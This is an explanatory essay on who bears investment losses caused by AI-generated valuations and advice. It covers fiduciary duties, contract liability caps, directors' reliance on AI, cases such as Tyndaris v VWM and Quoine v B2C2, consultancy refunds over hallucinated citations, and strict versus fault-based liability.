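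In English law, a fiduciary duty is the duty not to put one's own interests first. A management company would breach it by inflating a valuation to earn a higher fee, but not by making an honest mistake about growth. US investment advisers have a broader fiduciary duty, which includes a duty of care.

The analyst will hardly ever pay for the loss herself. Her employer is normally liable for her carelessness at work. The employer can in theory recover the money from her, as the House of Lords held in a 1957 case about a lorry driver, but employers rarely try. She may still lose her job as the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

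### Contract terms that leave the loss with investors

Agreements for private funds often make the management company liable only for fraud, wilful default or gross negligence. An analyst who misses one wrong growth rate has probably been careless but not grossly negligent. The fund would have a better case against an executive who knew that reviewers had four minutes and no filings. Many agreements also let the management company pay its legal costs out of the fund, so investors may be paying for the defence against their own claim. Firms have much less freedom to limit their liability to retail clients, because they cannot contract out of their duties under the FCA's rules.

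Software suppliers typically limit their liability further. In a standard contract for an AI tool, the supplier does not promise accurate outputs, requires the customer to check them, excludes liability for lost profits, and caps damages at about a year's fees. If the management company pays 500,000 a year for the tool, the cap would cover 0.2% of the 238 million. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for a large company that had lawyers and could have negotiated.

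A supplier is unlikely to guarantee every growth rate, but the management company could ask it to report known faults, announce changes to the model and keep logs. The supplier might agree to these narrower promises, and to a higher cap on its liability for breaking them.

The model's developer is even harder to hold liable. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce's view is that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. A wrong number in a valuation is arguably foreseeable, so the developer's better defence is that it never took on responsibility for this purchase. English law seldom allows negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties who had no dealings with each other.

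A management company that has to pay the fund will therefore probably share most of the loss with its insurer. It may not be able to avoid liability by showing that the supplier did the work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) notes that the taskforce's final statement expands on non-delegable duties, for which a company remains liable even if someone else performs the task.

### Directors who rely on an AI's plan

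Directors owe their duties to the company, not directly to its shareholders. If the manufacturer's new market fails and costs it 250 million, the manufacturer itself would have to sue its directors, or a shareholder could do so on its behalf with a court's permission.

Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may take advice from an AI, but they must judge that advice for themselves. If the plan failed, that would not in itself be a breach, because a careful board can accept a 40% chance of failure. Directors who never asked how much the plan could lose would be much harder to defend, particularly if they would have rejected it had they known. A UK company cannot exempt its directors from liability for negligence in advance, though it can insure them. A court can excuse a director who acted honestly and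 reasonably.

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, gives directors more protection by letting companies exempt them from paying damages for careless decisions. The state introduced this rule after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which its Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without a valuation study. The case settled for $23.5 million.

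Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI is none of these, so directors who took a plan straight from a chatbot could not count on that protection. They would be safer if an officer had examined the plan and presented it as her own. This gives boards a legal reason to want a person to put their name to an AI's work, even if that person adds nothing to it.

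### Firms that knew their models were faulty

Few AI liability cases have yet reached the courts, according to Burges Salmon, another law firm. The closest precedents in investment concern older kinds of software, and none of the four cases below involves generative AI.

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian firm, managed institutions' money with a quantitative model. In April 2007, a coding error entered the model (InvestmentNews, *Axa pays $240M to settle claim it hid flaw in quant model*) and disabled a key element for managing risk (AP, *AXA Rosenberg Paying $242M To Settle Case On Code*). The firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, learned of the error in June 2009. The SEC found that he told others to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately (PLANSPONSOR, *SEC Charges Quant Manager With Fraud*, 2011). That October, he denied that the model had any significant errors.

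The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million, according to the SEC (2012). In the 2011 settlement, the firm and its affiliates repaid clients in full and paid a $25 million penalty. Courthouse News' *SEC Whacks Quant* reports that Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The SEC took no action against another senior executive, who had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated with investigators.

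The man who ordered the concealment therefore paid about 1% of the total. The SEC's case also depended on the concealment rather than the mistake. An analyst who discovers after the purchase that the 3% had no support can make her firm's position much worse by keeping quiet.

Employees at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, had recognised weaknesses in its models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023, according to the SEC (2025). In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The changes cost some clients about $165 million and gave others more than $400 million in unintended gains, according to the law firm Carlton Fields.

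Two Sigma repaid the $165 million to the clients who had lost money, even though other clients had gained more than that. It also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings, in a settlement that also covered a separate breach of the rules protecting whistleblowers. Prosecutors later charged the employee, Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering (Foley & Lardner, 2025).

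A firm that uses language models could easily find itself in Two Sigma's position. Suppose its own tests show that a model invents growth rates when the filings give no guidance. The firm cannot remove every fault from the model, but the SEC faulted Two Sigma for failing to respond reasonably to weaknesses it knew about, not for having imperfect models. It would be reasonable for the firm to block growth rates that have no source, and unreasonable to ignore the test results.

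### A dispute over who set the stop-loss

The dispute in *Tyndaris v VWM* goes back to a 2017 meeting between the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan and Raffaele Costa of the investment manager Tyndaris. Costa described a fund run entirely by AI, in which a supercomputer called K1 would gauge market sentiment from news and social media and trade US share futures. Li's company, VWM, wanted no human intervention, to avoid emotion and bias, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019).

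Bloomberg's *Can You Sue a Robot When it Loses Your Fortunes?* reports that Li let K1 manage $2.5 billion, $250 million of it his own cash and the rest borrowed. On 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of futures. Prices fell after bad inflation figures and recovered within hours, but by then a stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit the damage, had closed the position at a loss of $20.5 million.

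Tyndaris sued VWM for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million. VWM relied mainly on misrepresentation, which requires a false statement that led the claimant to enter the contract. The parties also disputed whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent manager and how much human intervention was appropriate. The case was due for trial in 2020, but no court appears to have published a decision on who should bear the loss.

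The stop-loss shows how such a dispute can arise. Li said he had been told that K1 would set it daily through its own learning. Costa denied this and said he had told Li that people would set it. The founder of the company that developed K1 said that K1 was never designed to set a stop-loss, and that it was up to Tyndaris whether and how to act on its signals. A similar dispute could arise over a growth rate if the contract does not specify who chooses it. A client who asked for no human review would also find it awkward to complain that nobody had reviewed the trades.

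Simmons & Simmons expected that parties might one day argue that an AI's independent decision broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the loss. The firm thought this argument was unlikely to persuade a court in the short term.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The fund might try to undo the purchase and recover the 238 million from the seller by arguing that the purchase was a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) suggests that this would fail.

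Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Its platform ran short of orders, and its software began closing the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them at the best price available. The only sell orders left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program quoted 10 bitcoin per ether when it had no other prices to work from, while the market rate was about 0.04.

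B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Under the law of mistake, a court may undo a contract if one side knew that the other was mistaken about its terms. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades before they happened. The majority of the court therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contract. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to exploit this. The majority found no such knowledge, because he had set the price to keep his program running when it had no market data.

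The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost its claim for breach of trust. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have let a court set the trades aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error.

The fund's mistake gives it weaker grounds for undoing the contract than the customers had, because it knew the price and was wrong only about what the company was worth. To recover from the seller, the fund would need to show something more, such as a false statement about the company's growth.

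The Singapore court based its reasoning on deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Language models are often less predictable, and the taskforce's draft statement defined AI partly by an unpredictable relationship between input and output, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. The developer of a language model never decided that this company should grow by 3%, so examining the developer's state of mind would reveal little. The court also mentioned the person running the program, and that part of the test fits a language model better. If a person must approve the purchase, a court can ask what that person knew when signing instead of reconstructing what a programmer thought.

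### Refunds and settlements over generative AI

No published judgment or settlement seems to have decided who pays when a language model's faulty valuation causes an investment loss. The clearest example so far of payment for a professional firm's AI errors comes from consulting.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia to review a computer system that automated penalties for welfare recipients. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte's report cited non-existent research papers and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the review had been retained.

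The refund covered part of the fee and did not compensate anyone for a decision based on the report. If the fund had paid a consultant 2 million for its valuation, a refund at the same rate would be 440,000, leaving more than 237 million of the loss uncovered.

Other large firms have had similar trouble. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, recounts that KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and others denied its claims about them. In November, Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reported an accusation that an Accenture paper contained up to 15 fake citations and case studies.

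An investor who relied on a freely published report would find it harder to recover a loss than a paying client would. They have no contract with the consultancy, and a consultancy does not usually take on responsibility to every reader. They would also have to show that a fake citation caused the loss, rather than their own optimism about the investment.

Financial enforcement has mostly concerned lies about AI. The head of a supposed AI hedge fund settled with the SEC for $4.1 million (Ruscoe, 2025, *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal*). In September 2026 the SEC alleged that fake AI trading schemes had cost investors more than $15 million (Claims Journal, 2026, *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says*). US securities class actions, brought by shareholders, rose 30% in the first half of 2026, with AI cases dominant (Randall, 2026, *AI lawsuits surge to dominate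 securities class action filings in 2026*). These suits typically allege that a company misled its investors, which is easier to prove than a careless choice of growth rate.

### How a record of human review cuts both ways

A firm accused of negligence will point to its reviewer as evidence of care. The claimant will answer that the reviewer had a chance to stop the error and did not. Which argument works depends on what the reviewer did, and on whom the firm is arguing against:

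| What the record shows | Fund's claim against the management company | Management company's claim against the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst studied the filings for two hours and judged 3% defensible | Helps the company, because she took care | Mixed: even careful checking missed the fault, but she had every chance to find it |
| She approved the draft after four minutes and opened no filings | Hurts the company | Hurts the company, especially if it had promised to check outputs |
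| She noted that 3% looked high, then approved it | Hurts the company most, because she had noticed the problem | Hurts the company, because it went ahead anyway |
| Only her signature | Gives the company little proof of care | Gives the company little proof that it checked anything |

Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce's final statement treats contributory negligence, the claimant's own carelessness, as a partial defence to claims over AI. If a court found the management company half to blame, it could reduce the supplier's share of the 238 million to 119 million. With a contractual cap of 500,000, the supplier would owe the same amount either way.

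The firm is safer if it keeps the analyst's note about the 3% and has someone resolve the doubt before the purchase than if it has analysts write less down. The note would help the fund's lawyers, as would test results showing that reviewers caught only a third of planted errors, but a firm without records has little with which to defend a careful analyst. Deliberate ignorance is also a poor defence, because the court in *Quoine* explained that shutting one's eyes to the obvious can count as actual knowledge.

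### People who take investment advice from chatbots

The fund at least has a contract with a regulated company, but a person who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to put her pension into a single company's shares may have no regulated adviser and no one to complain to.

If a regulated UK adviser gave her unsuitable advice, she could complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to compensate her. She could also sue for losses caused by a breach of the FCA's rules, and a compensation scheme might pay if the firm had failed. These routes depend on the firm being authorised or the activity being regulated. Mills found that about 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few know that formal routes to redress will not apply. He warns that these tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight, and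 he recommends, among other things, adapting the boundary of regulation.

She could still sue the chatbot's provider under ordinary law. Its terms probably include a warning that answers may be wrong and that she should not rely on them for financial decisions. UK consumer law can override unfair terms, but a prominent warning would make it harder for her to prove that relying on the answer was reasonable. It would be harder for the provider to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because she had told the chatbot what she meant to do with her pension. She would also have to show that she would have invested differently without the answer.

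A customer who received the same bad investment advice from her bank's chatbot and from a general-purpose one could have a good claim against the bank but a doubtful one against the other provider. Legal IT Insider reports the taskforce's view that businesses cannot avoid legal responsibility simply because a chatbot produced false information. A Canadian tribunal took the same view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares.

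Lawsuits about other kinds of advice may clarify the law. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a claim that OpenAI's chatbot broke California law by advising a man on treatment. An investor could try a similar argument, since giving personal investment advice for a living usually requires authorisation too. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that US courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. That removes one defence, but the investor would still have to prove her case.

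### Strict liability or liability for fault

Most of the claims above require the claimant to prove fault. Under strict liability, the firm that used the AI would pay for losses from the AI's errors even if everyone had been careful. The two rules give firms different reasons to prevent errors.

Suppose an undetected error costs investors £100,000 on average, and courts accept thorough review as reasonable care. A firm that already reviews thoroughly could also buy a better tool (figures in thousands of pounds per valuation):

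| | Thorough review | Thorough review and a better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Share of valuations still wrong | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss from those errors | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Firm's cost if liable only for fault | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Firm's cost under strict liability | 5.0 | 4.5 |

If a better AI tool costs £1,000 and prevents £1,500 of investor losses, a firm that is liable only for fault and already meets the standard of care has no legal reason to buy it. Investors bear the losses the tool would have prevented. Under strict liability, the firm would bear those losses itself, so buying the tool would save it £500. A court could instead rule that reasonable care requires the better tool, but judges are better placed to assess whether someone opened a filing than whether a firm chose the right model.

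Strict liability would also discourage rubber-stamping. A reviewer's signature can help a firm defend itself against a claim of carelessness, so under a fault rule the firm may pay for reviews that catch no errors. Under strict liability, a review is worth its cost to the firm only if it prevents losses.

The standard for fault can change as technology improves. According to the barristers' chambers 5RB, the taskforce's statement addresses whether not using AI could be negligent. A firm that checks growth rates only by hand might one day have to explain why it did not use software that would have flagged the 3%.

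Strict liability could do harm if it applied only to AI. For example, an AI might get 5% of valuations wrong while careful analysts get 10% wrong. If each error cost investors £100,000, the firm would owe an average of £5,000 in compensation per AI valuation, but nothing for the analysts' errors because they had taken care. The firm might then keep its analysts, leaving investors with twice as many errors. To avoid this, a strict rule would have to cover valuation errors by both people and AI.

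Such a rule would also have to separate errors from bad luck, because a firm that had to refund every loss would be insuring its clients against the market. Firms would raise their fees to cover the compensation, and some investors would rather pay less and carry the risk. A firm with too little capital might go bankrupt after a 238 million claim, so the rule would achieve little unless firms had to hold insurance. Insurers could then demand better controls. Simmons & Simmons predicted in 2019 that insurers' conditions might set standards for testing AI.

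Current strict-liability law offers investors almost no compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for investment losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

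A narrower rule might work. The management company could be strictly liable for factual errors, such as a cash flow that omits recorded refunds, but liable for matters of judgement, such as growth rates, only if it was at fault. The careful analyst's fund would then recover its 143 million without having to blame her. The parties would still argue about fault over the 3%, because the company could call it an optimistic judgement and the fund could reply that nothing in the file supported it.
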